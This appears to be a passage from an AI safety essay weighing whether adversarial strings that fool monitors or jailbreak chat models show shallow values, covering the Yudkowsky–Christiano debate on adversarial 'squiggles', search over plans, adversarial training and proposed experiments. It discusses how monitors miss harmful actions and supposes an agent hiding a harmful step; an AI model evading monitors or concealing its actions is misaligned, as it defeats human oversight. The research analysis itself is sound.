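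A string that fools a monitor is probably weak evidence about a chat model's values. Meade and colleagues found that chat models with different kinds of safety training varied greatly in how well they resisted adversarial strings, so a flaw in one network doesn't reliably predict a flaw in another. Monitors and chat models also have different tasks. A string may need to change a monitor's score only once, whereas a chat model makes a new choice at every token. This gives good values more opportunities to affect the result, provided that training has shaped more than the start of the response.

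A string can also work without changing a concept. In the attention experiments, suffixes kept most of the information about the harmful request from reaching the point where the answer began. *Any-Depth Alignment* found clear signs of harm in the model's activations while the model gave a harmful answer. Both results suggest that a concept can remain usable even when the behaviour that should depend on it fails.

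The objection is more serious when the two models share a base model or training data, because they may then rely on the same internal signs of harm. An error in those signs could make the monitor least reliable in the cases where the model's own values are wrong.

### A model that finds its own errors

Another objection is that, even without an attacker, a model that compares many possible plans and chooses the one it rates highest may find plans that it rates too highly. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns that a function can judge nearly every natural input correctly and still be unsafe for guiding a very large search through unnatural ones.

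Suppose a model rates all but one plan in a million correctly, and the exceptions are bad plans that it rates above every good one. Its chance of choosing a bad plan is about 1 in 100,000 if it considers ten plans, and over 99.99% if it considers ten million. The model's aims may be good in almost every situation anyone has tested, but a large search still leads it to the exceptions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who have both written extensively about the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about this in 2018. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, to leave "weird squiggles" in what they learn. These are inputs that look normal by the standards of the training data but get the wrong result. He predicted that by the time people tried to build human-level AI, every competitive training method would still leave squiggles that a powerful intelligence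 could find. He also thought that no realistic increase in computing power would remove them.

Christiano thought that classifying every altered picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. With enough of both, he expected adversarial training to work. In its standard form, adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

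$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* finds some support for Christiano's view in a classifier of handwritten digits that Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained this way. To fool it, an attacker had to make changes that a person would understand, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 so that it looked like a 4 or a 7. The essay, whose author claims no special expertise, also treats the pictures that changed people's answers as a clue that the squiggles can be removed. The finding that larger language models gain robustness when they train on attacks also suggests this.

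Other results support Yudkowsky's view. Carlini says progress towards robust CIFAR-10 image classifiers levelled off after 2020. In Go, new adversaries kept beating KataGo even after nine rounds of adversarial training.

Yudkowsky also specified that the method be *competitive*, but robustness has tended to reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. According to FAR.AI, one of the best defences of 2022 classified 84% of unaltered pictures correctly on a standard test, which ordinary classifiers had achieved four years earlier. When its answers also had to be guaranteed against changes too small to see, its accuracy fell to 54.6%, below the 62% of a well-known network from 2012.

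Even if adversarial training worked completely for pictures, it might not work for values. It needs a correct label for every altered input, and a slightly altered picture of a cat can keep its label because it still shows a cat. But a small change can turn a good plan into a bad one, so the original label can't be reused. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that asking people to judge each altered case would be slow, and that their judgements may have adversarial examples too. The commenter also suspects that adversarial training doesn't fix the underlying problem.

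A second commenter explains why success at generating pictures isn't much reassurance either. A program that generates a human face produces another example like those in its training data, so nobody would expect strange errors. But asking for an extremely unlikely example, such as a plan rated far higher than any in the data, amounts to a search among examples the program has learned almost nothing about.

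Developers can reduce this problem by limiting the search. FAR.AI describes a method that takes several answers from a model trained to imitate people and keeps the highest-rated one. In the earlier example, choosing among 100 plans would carry only a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a bad one. But the best of 100 ordinary plans may not be much better than the plans people already make. The more a developer wants a model to find new solutions, the more the model's own judgement needs the robustness that FAR.AI asks of overseers.

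### Observations that would favour each side

The case that models' values are shallow would be stronger if models often failed without any search for adversarial strings, for example when users reworded a harmful request or sampled several answers. It would also be stronger if safety training on one subject didn't carry over to another. A model that learned to stop halfway through instructions for burglary but not for fraud would probably have learned a habit tied to particular topics.

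An agent's behaviour once the string is no longer in its input would be especially informative. If the string had made the agent take one harmful step, and the agent then noticed and reported the mistake, the step would be better explained as a passing error. If the agent instead hid the step or pursued the harmful goal in ways nobody had asked for, the problem would be more serious than a weak refusal.

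The closest equivalent of Gaziv and colleagues' experiment for language models would be to search for text that changes the behaviour of a model with extensive adversarial training. If the shortest text that worked was a good argument, or new information that made the request harmless, the model would be responding to much the same things as a thoughtful person. If that text was still gibberish, the training would not have removed Yudkowsky's squiggles.

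Researchers could test the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky more directly by repeating the same attacks on progressively larger, adversarially trained models and recording how much computing power each successful attack took. The results would favour Christiano's prediction if that amount grew relative to the computing power used for training, and Yudkowsky's if the ratio stayed constant or fell.

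Whether monitors deserve more attention than the models they watch depends on where successful attacks come from. A developer could record each known case in which a monitor missed a harmful action and trace the text responsible to a user, an outside document or the model. If most of the text came from the model, that would support FAR.AI's priorities. If most came from users and documents, the developer would have more reason to make the model harder to trick. The records would leave out misses that no one discovered, so the developer would also need controlled tests in which the harmful actions are known in advance.
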